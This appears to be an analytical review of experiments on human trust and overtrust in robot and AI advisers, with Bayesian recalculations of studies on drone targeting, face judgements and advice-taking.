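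For the online participants, x = (67.3 − 41.3 + 65.0) / 2, or 45.5. They would have abandoned 70% of their right answers and 62% of their wrong ones. Someone who switched at random in 67.3% of disagreements would have finished with an accuracy of about 45%. The participants finished with 41.3%, so they chose which answers to keep slightly worse than chance.

Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite, that people were more willing to abandon wrong answers than right ones. They found this in both experiments using a regression, a statistical model that predicts switching from several factors at once. In the second experiment, the odds of switching were about twice as high for wrong answers (a log-odds coefficient of 0.74). Combined with the overall switching rate of 67.3%, this would mean that people abandoned about 62% of their right answers and 77% of their wrong ones. Their accuracy after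 disagreement would then be about 52%, not 41.3%.

The calculation assumes that first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as when it agreed. That should be roughly true when a robot disagrees at random, and a small difference wouldn't change the result. People would have abandoned right answers no more often than wrong ones only if their first answers were right 75% of the time when the robot was about to disagree and 55% when it was about to agree. To match the regression coefficient, the two figures would have to be about 85% and 45%, and 45% is worse than guessing.

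A confusion over signs doesn't explain the conflict either. According to the published key, the regression predicts abandoning the first answer, but its intercept would then imply that students abandoned roughly a fifth of their answers after the robot agreed, when they abandoned 1.2%. The numbers fit if the model instead predicts keeping the first answer, as some statistical packages do by default. Read that way, the regression implies that students abandoned about 53% of right answers and 72% of wrong ones, almost exactly as in the count above. For the online sample, it still implies that people abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones.

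The error is therefore most likely in the 41.3% figure, or in how the researchers defined the set of answers behind it. The data are public, so a recount could resolve this. A fall from 65% to about 52% would still be substantial, but it would be smaller than the students' fall of 18 points, and the online participants would no longer appear to have ended up worse than chance.

### Bodies, voices and perceived intelligence

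Half of the students worked with a life-size humanoid robot standing two metres away, and the others with a projection of the same robot on a screen. Holbrook and colleagues expected the physical robot to have more influence, but found no difference in answers or decisions to fire. The students rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 out of 5, against 3.86). The null result is not strong evidence that physical presence makes no difference, because the confidence interval for the interaction between the robot's physical presence and its disagreement ran from about a quarter to more than three times the odds.

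The second experiment compared three robots on a screen. One was the same talking humanoid, and another was a box with cameras that spoke the same lines. The third was the same box, but it stopped talking after introducing the task and displayed "enemy" or "ally" in a text window. When the robot disagreed, participants switched in 67.9% of cases with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking box and 65.1% with the silent one.

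Holbrook and colleagues report a modest but statistically significant effect of humanlike interaction. But their test also includes trials in which the robot agreed, when people rarely changed their minds. After a disagreement, the rates of switching differed by 2.8 percentage points between the two robots. Each robot disagreed about 850 times, so that difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points even if every decision was independent, and it could easily be due to chance.

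People who kept their original judgement lost more confidence when the humanoid robot disagreed (10.6 points) than when the silent box did (7.1). People who switched to the robot's judgement gained more confidence from the silent box (6.8 points) than from the humanoid (2.6), contrary to the researchers' prediction.

Participants rated the talking box as about as humanlike as the humanoid, so the manipulation may have been too weak. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a humanlike form matters when it suits the job, and a photograph-matching task doesn't require a face. The later study *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots* (Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) fits this idea. It found that a humanlike body affected how far people would trust a robot with valuables, passwords, pets or children.

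How intelligent people thought the robot was mattered more than how it looked. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to switch when it disagreed and gained more confidence when it agreed. (The published coefficients for switching have a minus sign, which makes sense if the model predicted keeping the first answer.) In the second experiment, people also rated how well they and the robot could do this particular task, from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"). On average, they gave the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85, and those who rated the robot further above themselves switched more.

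Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people switched at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not just to be polite or to obey. This is plausible, but participants rated the robot after the 12 trials. Someone who has just changed their answer four times to match the robot's has a reason to rate it as competent, because that justifies switching. To rule this out, the researchers would have to collect the ratings before the first disagreement, or give different participants different information about the robot's ability.

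### What six disagreements in twelve reveal

Holbrook and colleagues say that participants could reasonably have concluded that a robot that disagreed half the time was faulty. An ideal observer can work out how strong that inference is without seeing any correct answers, because a good robot and a bad one disagree with a person at different rates.

Suppose the observer thinks at the start that the robot is equally likely to be good, with a reliability of 90%, or to be guessing, with a reliability of 50%. Let p be the observer's own accuracy and r the robot's reliability, and suppose that the two make their errors independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which has the probability

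d = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

If the robot guesses, the chance that it disagrees with the person, d, is 0.5 however accurate the person is. If the robot is right 90% of the time and the person 72%, d is 0.72 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.9, or 0.324. Over 12 trials, this person should expect about four disagreements with the good robot and six with the guessing one.

The probability of six disagreements and six agreements in a particular order is d⁶(1 − d)⁶. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds that the robot is good by

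(0.324 × 0.676)⁶ / (0.5 × 0.5)⁶ = 0.876⁶ ≈ 0.45

The odds start at 1 and fall to 0.45, a probability of 0.45 / 1.45, or 31%. A person who is right only 55% of the time learns almost nothing, because the good robot would disagree with them in 46% of trials. The factor is then (0.46 × 0.54 / 0.25)⁶, or 0.96, and the probability falls only to 49%.

The table also shows the online participants' accuracy. The last column is the reliability the observer should expect from the robot on the next trial, averaged over both possibilities according to their probabilities. For the top row, this is 0.49 × 90% + 0.51 × 50%, or about 70%.

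| Person's own accuracy | How often a 90% robot would disagree | Chance that the robot is good, after 6 disagreements in 12 | Reliability to expect next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 46% | 49% | 70% |
| 65% | 38% | 41% | 66% |
| 72% | 32% | 31% | 62% |

The less accurate a person is, the less they can learn about a robot from disagreeing with it. Someone who guesses would disagree half the time with a robot that never made a mistake. At the rate of disagreement in this experiment, a person who is right 72% of the time would need about 45 trials to bring the probability that the robot is good down to 5%, and a person who is right 55% of the time would need more than 900. Some experiments on learning from agreement run to hundreds of trials.

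The robot agreed with everyone in the practice trial, which weakens the evidence against it a little further. If the observer counts that trial, and their accuracy was the same as in the other trials, the 31% becomes 38% and the 49% becomes 51%. Only the 51% is above the starting point of 50%. Twelve trials could hardly show that the robot was unreliable, but they gave nobody much reason to trust it more than they had at the start.

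People who know which of their answers are reliable can learn more about the robot from its disagreements. Suppose a person is 90% accurate on six of the targets and guesses on the other six, for an average of 70%, and the robot disagrees with three answers of each kind. The guesses carry no information about the robot, but a 90% accurate robot would contradict a reliable answer only 18% of the time. The probability that the robot is good then falls to 17%, compared with 34% for an observer who treats all 12 answers as 70% accurate. Participants could have used their own confidence this way, but the published results don't show whether any did. The main regressions also have no term for the trial number, so they can't show whether switching became rarer as disagreements accumulated, as it should for this observer.

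### Was it a mistake to switch?

Holbrook and colleagues have no doubt that participants overtrusted the robot. It told them it could make mistakes and then gave useless advice, but they still followed it in most disagreements while believing, at least for the purposes of the simulation, that lives were at stake. The word "overtrusted" fits when judged against the robot's real reliability, because people who were 72% accurate gave up right answers to follow random advice.

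By the switching rule, a person should give up their answer when they expect the robot to be more reliable than they are on that question. The ideal observer starts by expecting the robot to be right 70% of the time. A person who is right 65% of the time should therefore switch at first, and even after 12 trials the robot's expected reliability is still slightly higher, at 66%. A person who is right 72% of the time should usually keep their answer, but before the first trial their advantage is only two points. Judged against this observer, a switching rate of 58% or 67% does not prove that people reasoned badly, especially when they switch mostly on answers they are less sure of.

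The result depends heavily on the starting belief. A person who is right 72% of the time would still switch on an average answer after all 12 trials only if they had begun at least 73% sure that the robot was the good one. Participants had some reason to start that high. The task was to remember which of two symbols had appeared on a photograph a few seconds earlier, which an ordinary computer with a camera does almost perfectly, and the researchers had introduced the robot as a partner that would help. But the robot had warned that it could make mistakes, so participants who took the warning seriously had less reason to start so high.

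The ratings of ability are better evidence for overtrust than the switching rate. By the end of the experiment, the online participants rated the robot's ability almost a full point above their own on a five-point scale. The observer in the table, with the same accuracy, ends up rating the two about equal. Participants must have started with a higher opinion of the robot, underestimated themselves, or learned too little from the disagreements. Nobody told them how well they were doing, so they had little protection against underestimating themselves.

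The confidence ratings can't settle the question because they aren't probabilities. But suppose 0 means a pure guess, or 50%, and 100 means certainty. The students who switched gave their first answers an average rating of 49, so they went from about 74% sure of one answer to about 74% sure of its opposite. Under Bayes' rule, that shift makes sense only if they thought the robot was about 89% reliable. On the same scale, the confidence of students who kept their answers despite the robot's disagreement fell from 83% to 78%, which implies a reliability of about 58%, and the rise in confidence when the robot agreed implies about 63%.

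Participants seem to have given the robot more weight when choosing an answer than when rating how sure they were. People who switched may have thought more highly of the robot than people who held firm, but if that were the whole explanation, the robot's agreement should have raised confidence more than it did, because it agreed with people whatever they thought of it. The difference in weight is a rough inference from averages, and a different interpretation of the confidence scale would change it.

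Other researchers define overtrust by the outcome, which avoids the question of whether the person's belief was reasonable. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as how often people switch to the machine's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance as how often they refuse to switch when it is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind* (2025), which uses the same division, people switched in 48% of disagreements when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. The students in the drone simulation switched in about 72% and 53%, respectively.

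These definitions are useful for measuring harm but too strict for judging people, since a guard who sensibly follows a 90% reliable robot will still count as overtrusting it one time in ten. They can also make a useless robot look helpful. The students switched more often when the robot was right, even though its advice contained no information, because they were less attached to their own wrong answers than their right ones.

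### Cadets and soldiers

Later studies in military settings found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

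The cadets changed their answer after 14% of recommendations and the public after 23%. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, however accurate the person is, so if nobody changed their answer when the advice agreed with them, the two groups did so in roughly 28% and 46% of disagreements. Elsewhere in the analysis, Kahn and colleagues give rates about half as large, 6.5% and 11.6%. On either set of figures, both groups changed their answers less often than the participants in the drone simulation.

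They also had more information. They had practised on five aircraft and learned the correct answers, and in the easier rounds they could check every feature against a guide, so they could often see that the advice was wrong. The cadets scored 77% in practice and the public 52%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and familiarity with AI made the cadets better judges of advice, and the cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores. But the two groups also differed in nationality and in the year of the survey, so the training is one of several possible causes.

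Kahn and colleagues also conclude that participants rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, while both groups failed to follow right advice in about 45%. The 45% figure is doubtful. The researchers describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the totals (516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public) are almost exactly what they would be if the researchers had counted every easier trial with AI advice. The 45% would then include many cases in which the advice confirmed a right answer and the participant had nothing to change.

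*Black Box Warfare* (2026) most strongly challenges the idea that soldiers defer to machines. The study tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, it found strong evidence of "algorithmic aversion", a reluctance to rely on a machine, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he carried out with two colleagues. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, and more detailed information closed the gap. He warns that this is a single study with clear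 limitations.

The Israeli experiments don't refute the drone simulation's result, because they compared trust in a machine with trust in a human analyst, and a person can prefer the analyst while trusting both too much. The drone simulation had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have deferred just as often to a stranger who said "I don't agree". The decisions also differ. Refusing to approve a strike is the cautious choice, so apparent aversion to an algorithm may partly be aversion to killing on evidence that one can't inspect.

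Researchers at the Australian Army Research Centre recorded how people acted in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. They too concluded that people don't always believe an AI tool's output. None of these studies repeats the drone simulation with soldiers, so the effect of military experience on that task is still unknown.

### What the researchers would change

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears little resemblance to real targeting, where nobody identifies enemies by remembering check marks. They designed the simulation to make decisions feel grave, but concede that it was not especially stressful. They want other researchers to test soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff in more realistic settings, perhaps in virtual reality. They suspect that stress would make people trust machines more, because it makes them keener to act effectively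 and to bond with a team. The military studies so far do not support this guess.

As a remedy, they propose "cognitive forcing functions", rules that make a person think before relying on a machine. An operator might have to deliberate for a set time before seeing the advice, or have to ask for it. Earlier researchers had reduced overtrust this way in a task about planning healthy meals. However, participants in the drone simulation had already chosen an answer and rated their confidence before the robot spoke, and they still deferred to it. A longer pause might help people who hadn't thought hard enough, but the participants could not have worked out how reliable the robot was by thinking longer.

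Holbrook and colleagues also consider the reply that engineers should build better machines. They accept this for narrow problems in which AI clearly outperforms people. But they argue that in war it is often hard to establish the right answer, for example when officials presume that everyone killed in a strike was a combatant. A system trained on such records may repeat their errors, and tests against the same records may overstate its accuracy.

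In the university's article, Holbrook calls for "a healthy skepticism about AI". Applied to every robot, skepticism can also reduce accuracy. A person who is right 72% of the time and ignores a 90% reliable robot loses 18 points of accuracy, nearly as much as the 22 points they would lose by always obeying a robot that guesses. Skepticism helps only when it is directed at unreliable machines, and people need some information about a machine's past performance to identify them. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment used such information. They changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from a source described as extensively tested, and after 4.6% when the source was still in testing, while the young civilians responded almost equally to both.

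## Judging a machine's reliability by how often it agrees

Someone who never learns the correct answers can still count how often a machine agrees with them. In the drone simulation, 12 trials were too few for an ideal observer to learn much from that count. In longer experiments, people treat agreement as a sign of reliability. How good a sign it is depends on the person's accuracy and on whether the machine makes the same mistakes.

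### What agreement reveals

The probability of agreement, A, is what remains after subtracting the probability of disagreement, d, from 1. With p for the person's accuracy, r for the machine's reliability and independent errors, as in the drone calculation, it is

A = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

which rearranges to

2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2r − 1)

Each bracket on the right is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is never wrong. So if the person guesses, A is 50% however reliable the machine is.

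| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with a 60% reliable machine | Agreement with a 90% reliable machine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 66% |
| 90% | 58% | 82% |
| 100% | 60% | 90% |

For a person who is right 70% of the time, two machines that differ by 30 points in reliability differ by only 12 points in agreement. To work back from agreement to reliability, the person also has to know their own accuracy:

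r = (A + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

Under the formula, a person who does better than guessing agrees most often with a perfect machine, and A then equals p, the person's own accuracy. A machine that agrees with someone more often than that person is right must share some of their errors.

### 560 faces and an AI that did not exist

Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues studied 34 people who judged whether pictures of faces were real or AI-generated. *eLife*, which publishes preprints together with their reviews, released their paper, *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, in December 2025. Each participant saw 560 faces, half of them real, and had up to two seconds to press a key for each. A coloured human icon then showed their answer, and 0.3 seconds later a robot icon showed the AI's. After every 28 faces, participants rated the AI's reliability from 0% to 100%.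 They never learned which faces were real. Because they could not revise their answers, the experiment measured trust but not reliance.

The computer repeated the participant's own answer on 21 of every 28 faces and reversed it on the other seven, in random order. No AI was involved, but participants believed that an independent system was rating the same pictures. The briefing also told them that human input was needed to determine when a face looks real or fake, which encouraged them to treat their own judgement as the standard.

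How often the AI agreed with participants was no guide to its reliability here. Participants were right about 50% of the time, as were people in an earlier study of the same collection of faces. The simulated AI copied a participant's answer three times in four and reversed it the fourth time, so it was also right about half the time. A real AI working independently would have agreed with these participants on about half of the faces, however good it was. The researchers programmed the 75% agreement, so it was not evidence of how well anyone could detect a fake.

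Participants did not know that they were guessing, so what they should have concluded from 75% agreement depends on how accurate they believed they were. By the formula, someone who thinks they are right 90% of the time should infer that the AI is about 81% reliable. Someone who thinks they are right 80% of the time should infer 92%, and someone who thinks they are right 75% of the time should infer that the AI is perfect. Anyone who rated their own accuracy below 75% but above chance had reason to suspect that the AI's judgements were not independent of theirs.

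The ratings varied widely between participants. Many stayed close to their own average across the 20 blocks, while others drifted steadily up or down. The rate of agreement was the same in every block, so a change in the AI's record can't explain these drifts. These participants may have changed their opinion of their own skill, remembered a few striking disagreements, or simply wavered on a scale that had no fixed reference points.

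### How the brain responded to disagreement

The researchers recorded electrical activity from 64 electrodes on the scalp and compared the average response when the AI disagreed with the response when it agreed. At an electrode towards the back of the head, three differences followed the appearance of the robot icon:

| Time after the AI's answer | Difference when it disagreed | 95% interval | Usual interpretation |
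|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 seconds | −1.34 microvolts | −2.48 to −0.09 | Detecting a conflict |
| About 0.46 seconds | +1.83 microvolts | −0.15 to 4.19 | Redirecting attention |
| About 0.7 seconds | +3.08 microvolts | 1.14 to 4.94 | Updating working memory |

The middle estimate is the least certain because its interval includes zero. Earlier researchers saw a similar sequence when people watched a machine make an obvious mistake. Roeder and colleagues infer that participants experienced disagreement as a violation of trust, even though nobody could tell who was right.

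A simpler explanation for the brain responses is that disagreement was rare. Similar responses appear in "oddball" experiments, in which people mostly see one sort of picture and occasionally another, and the researchers accept that their task resembles one. An experimenter could separate surprise from lost trust by including a block in which the AI disagreed three times in four.

The response also depended on the participant's answer. After a participant chose "fake", disagreement produced the early negative difference (−1.74 microvolts) and almost no later positive difference. After "real", disagreement produced no reliable early difference, but it did produce a positive one of 2.36 microvolts at about half a second.

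Most participants favoured one answer, with 21 leaning towards "real" and 13 towards "fake", and people gave their preferred answer a modest 92 milliseconds faster. In those who leaned more strongly towards "fake", disagreement produced a larger negative difference at the front of the head and a larger positive one at the back. Roeder and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people's expectations shape how they take in the AI's answer.

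A bias like this can also distort the count of agreements. Suppose someone chooses "real" for 80% of faces, regardless of how the faces look. If half the faces are real, a perfect AI would agree with this person 50% of the time. A broken AI that displayed "real" for a random 80% of faces would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so it would look more reliable than the perfect one.

The finding most relevant to trust is that participants' brain activity before the AI answered varied with the changes in their reliability ratings from block to block. This activity occurred about half a second before the robot icon appeared, while participants were still looking at the face. The link was strongest on trials in which the participant chose "real" and the AI agreed. Roeder and colleagues suggest that people drew on their confidence in their own decisions when they rated the AI, but they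 did not ask participants how confident they were, and they had only one reliability rating for every 28 trials. At the electrode and moment they chose to illustrate the effect, the correlation was positive for 25 participants and negative for nine.

*eLife*'s editors judged *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias* useful but its design incomplete, because the unclear task structure and the way the AI's answers worked made the results hard to interpret. One reviewer objected that the AI's answers depended on the participants' own, so disagreement carried no information, and that it was unclear whether participants realised this. Another noted that the experiment had no condition without an AI and that people performing at chance might have pressed keys at random. Roeder and colleagues replied that participants believed the AI was genuine and that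 interviews after the session suggested they were engaged, and promised to analyse those interviews in a revision. They also argue that accuracy matters less than what participants experienced.

That defence is reasonable for a study of how the brain reacts to being contradicted. But the task can't show whether people adjust their trust sensibly, because no adjustment in it could have been right or wrong.

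### Confidence in place of the correct answer

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, had already tested whether people use their own confidence to judge an adviser. They call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. The surer a person is of their own answer, the more weight they give to the adviser's agreement or disagreement. An ideal observer in the drone simulation could have done the same.

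Participants saw two boxes of dots for 0.16 seconds and decided which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. The trials followed the usual judge–advisor sequence, with advice from one of several fictional advisers, represented by photographs and voices. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The other half got no feedback on individual trials. Everyone saw their overall accuracy at the end of each block, which helped them estimate p. The researchers measured trust through ratings of the advisers and influence through the change in confidence after advice.

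In the first experiment, with 46 people, two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Their errors were independent of the participant's. Participants rated the better advisers higher and followed them more. The researchers found no reliable difference between those who heard the tone and those who did not, but with 23 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the groups learned equally well. Among those without the tone, the effect of accuracy on influence was statistically significant, but its effect on ratings was not (p = 0.07).

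Counting agreements would have been a poor way to learn how reliable each adviser was. The formula gives 62% agreement with an adviser that is right 80% of the time and 54% with one that is right 60% of the time. Over the 100 times that each adviser spoke, the less reliable one would by chance agree more often in roughly one comparison in ten. Weighting agreements by confidence should work better.

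The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. The researchers fixed how often each adviser agreed when the participant was right and when the participant was wrong. In ten typical trials, a participant had seven right answers and three wrong ones:

| Adviser's accuracy | Overall agreement | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
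| 80% | 80% | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 |
| 80% | 60% | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 |
| 60% | 80% | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 |
| 60% | 60% | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 |

The adviser in the third row repeats most of the participant's mistakes, and the one in the second row corrects most of them. Without outcome feedback, participants gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often. Agreement accounted for about 18% of the variation in ratings, and accuracy made no detectable difference. With the tone, which let participants hear when they were wrong, accuracy accounted for 20% and agreement still for 6%.

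The results for influence were slightly different. Participants without the tone were influenced mainly by advisers who often agreed with them, but accurate advisers also influenced them a little more than inaccurate ones (p = 0.05). The heuristic predicts this for people whose confidence is partly informative, because an inaccurate adviser contradicts them more often on answers they are sure of.

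The third experiment tested the role of confidence directly. Three advisers were each right 70% of the time and agreed with participants 58% of the time. They differed only when the participant had answered correctly. One agreed with 80% of the participant's most confident right answers and 60% of the least confident ones, the second did the reverse, and the third agreed with 70% of both. If people only counted agreements, they would have rated all three the same.

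The 23 participants without outcome feedback gave the first adviser the highest rating. The 25 with feedback gave the highest rating to the second adviser, which tended to agree when they were unsure, although it clearly beat only the first adviser. The second adviser was more useful because it gave support when participants needed it. The evidence for the heuristic is weaker than this reversal suggests. Without outcome feedback, the first adviser's lead over the second was not statistically significant even on a one-sided test (p = 0.07), and participants rated the neutral adviser lowest, whereas the heuristic predicts a middle rating.

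Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of agents who used this heuristic to decide whom to trust. Without outcome feedback, accurate agents learned to tell good colleagues from bad ones, but inaccurate agents mostly did not, as the formula implies. When some agents shared a bias, they came to trust each other and distrust everyone else, but only if the agents could not see the correct answers.

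### From human advisers to machine learning models

The advisers in those experiments had human faces. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked whether people judge software the same way. Online workers predicted, from 22 facts about a speed date, whether one person wanted to see the other again. They could revise each answer after seeing a prediction that was presented as a machine learning model's but set by the researchers.

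In the first experiment, 301 participants began with 20 dates on which people in a pilot study had been confident and mostly unanimous. The majority's prediction and every version of the model were each right for 14 of them, but the versions agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of the dates. Nobody received outcome feedback. All participants then judged the same ten difficult dates with the same model predictions, so any difference in how much they relied on the model had to come from the first phase.

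People who had seen more agreement relied on the model more and thought it more accurate, more competent and easier to understand. The difference in reliance was clearest between those who had seen the most and the least agreement, whose rates of switching to the model's answer after a disagreement differed by about half a standard deviation. Yet the version that agreed least, which participants relied on least, had been right in all six cases where the majority was wrong, while the version that always agreed had been wrong in all six.

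In the second experiment, with 466 people, the researchers told participants after the first phase that the model had been right for either 50% or 80% of the dates. Participants relied on the model more when they were told the higher figure, and how often it had agreed with them no longer made a consistent difference. Those told that it was 80% accurate relied on it slightly less when it had agreed with them often, but this drop was not statistically significant.

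Lu and Yin suggest that frequent disagreement with an accurate model makes people doubt themselves. The formula supports this, because someone who knows the model's reliability r can use agreement to find their own accuracy p instead. A person who agrees half the time with an independent model that is 80% reliable must be doing no better than guessing, while one who agrees 80% of the time must always be right, so only the first has reason to follow the model.

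The third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure participants were when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed. Confident disagreement reduced reliance if participants had also been confident when they agreed, but had no detectable effect if they had been less sure. This is more complicated than the heuristic implies. The groups also differed in how often they agreed with the model, so the researchers kept only the 308 people who had agreed on at most eight of the 12 dates in the first phase. Selecting people by their behaviour after random assignment weakens the analysis, because it can make the groups differ in other ways.

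Lu and Yin measured reliance by how often people's final answers matched the model's and how often people switched after a disagreement. According to *Why not both?* (2023), a study of people working with AI, people's confidence in their own answers affects both numbers, so neither measures trust alone. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, random assignment and identical final tasks should have balanced confidence across the groups, so confidence alone could not have caused the differences between them unless earlier agreement had raised it.

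Agreement from a machine can raise people's confidence in themselves. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. The AI agreed with each participant on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. The amount of agreement had little effect on how far people relied on the AI in a second phase. It did raise their confidence in their own predictions, but only if they had received no feedback on outcomes. In that group, people who had seen five agreements rated their predictive ability 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had seen one. Nine agreements added a further 0.17 points, which was not statistically significant.

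Fogliato and colleagues take the weak effect on reliance as a warning against assuming that people treat algorithms as they treat other people. The choice of cases may also explain it. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so they could learn almost nothing about the AI from its agreement on them, whereas Lu and Yin used cases on which people felt sure. Fogliato and colleagues had also told everyone that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated and had shown those probabilities for each case, which left people less to infer from agreement. Participants who believed this description could reasonably take the AI's agreement as evidence of their own skill. They could not know that the researchers were producing that agreement by switching between two models.

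### Does trust need quantum probability?

These explanations assume that a person holds a definite opinion of the machine even when nobody asks for it. Roeder and colleagues mention an alternative, which they call speculative, from quantum cognition. This theory uses the mathematics of quantum physics to describe judgement and makes no claim about physics in the brain. Peter Bruza, one of the study's researchers, has helped develop the theory.

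*Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025) models how a person rates an AI's reliability as low, average or high. In an ordinary Markov model, the person is always at one of these levels and has some probability of moving to another. In the quantum model, the person is at all the levels at once and settles on one only when asked for a rating.

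The Bayesian and quantum models differ over whether asking participants for a rating partway through a session affects their later ratings. A Bayesian observer gains no evidence by stating a belief, so later ratings should be the same either way. Suppose that half of all participants would rate the AI "high" halfway through, and that 80% of these and 20% of the others would do so at the end. The Bayesian calculation gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%, at the end, whether or not anyone asked halfway. The simplest quantum version also gives 50% if somebody asked. If nobody asked, it gives 0.5 + 0.4 × cos θ, which can range from 10% to 90% depending on θ, an angle that researchers estimate from the data.

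An experimenter could test whether asking for ratings has any effect by asking one group throughout and another only at the end. Roeder and colleagues asked every participant after every block, so their ratings can't show whether it does. A difference between such groups would not require a quantum explanation, because people may remember an earlier rating and try to be consistent with it. The drifting ratings don't require one either, since participants' changing opinions of their own skill could produce them. The published results give no reason to prefer the more flexible model.

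### Confident errors and shared errors

Suppose a guard is right 70% of the time but believes the figure is 95%. A robot that is 90% reliable and makes its errors independently will agree with the guard in 66% of cases. Using the formula with the mistaken 95%, the guard estimates the robot's reliability at 68%. A second robot is only 60% reliable, but it agrees with the guard in 80% of cases because it repeats most of the guard's mistakes, as one of Pescetelli and Yeung's advisers did. The guard estimates its reliability at 83% and so chooses the worse robot.

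Weighting each case by confidence protects the guard only if the confident answers are usually right. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who received no outcome feedback were less accurate when they were more confident, and at the highest confidence level they did worse than chance. Suppose someone is right in 40% of the cases they feel surest about. In those cases, they will agree 42% of the time with a machine that is 90% reliable and 50% of the time with one that guesses at random, so a more reliable machine will look worse to them.

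A guard who knew that their own accuracy was 70% would avoid the mistake. The same formula would give 90% for the first robot, which is its true reliability. For the second it would give 125%, which is impossible, so the guard could tell that the robot's errors aren't independent of their own. But to learn their own accuracy, the guard needs the correct answers to at least some past cases.

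## When the correct answer follows the disagreement

When an experimenter reveals the correct answer after each decision, people can count a machine's successes and failures instead of inferring its reliability from how often it agrees with them. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether people only keep this count or also react to their own performance.

Their 75 participants did the picture-memory task described earlier and, after each trial, marked their trust in the algorithm on a line. The researchers converted each mark to a score from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants were told that it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. The measure of interest is the change in trust from one trial to the next, with 39 changes per participant.

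### Eight ways a trial can go

The first answer, the aid's recommendation and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The patterns depended on participants' answers, so not everyone produced all eight. The change in trust for each pattern is an average over the participants who produced it.

| First answer | Aid | Final answer | People with this pattern | Change in trust |
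|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 73 | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 71 | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 72 | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 5 | Not analysed |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 63 | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 63 | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 68 | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | Not analysed |

The two patterns Yang and colleagues left out hardly ever occurred, because they require someone to change an answer that the aid has just confirmed.

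Trust rose after every kind of correct recommendation and fell after every kind of wrong one. Agreement alone did not raise trust, although it had when experimenters withheld the correct answer. Trust fell 4.2 points when the aid agreed with a wrong answer, and it rose more when the aid contradicted a wrong answer than when it agreed with a right one. Even participants who rejected good advice and got the trial wrong trusted the aid a little more afterwards.

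### Why failures weigh more than successes

A failure by the aid changed trust about three times as much as a success. Yang and colleagues compared trials that differed only in whether the aid was right. When the first and final answers were both wrong, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 4.2 points and a right one raised it by 1.6. When both answers were right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points and a right one raised it by 1.2. Both differences were statistically significant, with effect sizes of 0.66 and 0.62 standard deviations.

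Earlier researchers had seen the same asymmetry, but their machines failed only once or twice in 20 to 50 trials, so surprise at a rare failure might have explained it. In this experiment, the least reliable aid failed in 12 of 40 trials. Yang and other colleagues call the asymmetry a "negativity bias" and have built it into mathematical models that predict trust from trial to trial.

An ideal observer would show it too. Suppose someone has seen 20 recommendations, 15 of them right, and takes the aid's reliability to be 75%. If the next one is right, the count becomes 16 out of 21, or 76.2%, a rise of 1.2 points. If it is wrong, the count becomes 15 out of 21, or 71.4%, a fall of 3.6 points. In general, if m is the share of right answers after n trials,

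rise after a success = (1 − m) / (n + 1)

fall after a failure = m / (n + 1)

The fall is therefore m / (1 − m) times as large as the rise. People expect a machine that is usually right to be right, so they learn more from its errors than from its successes.

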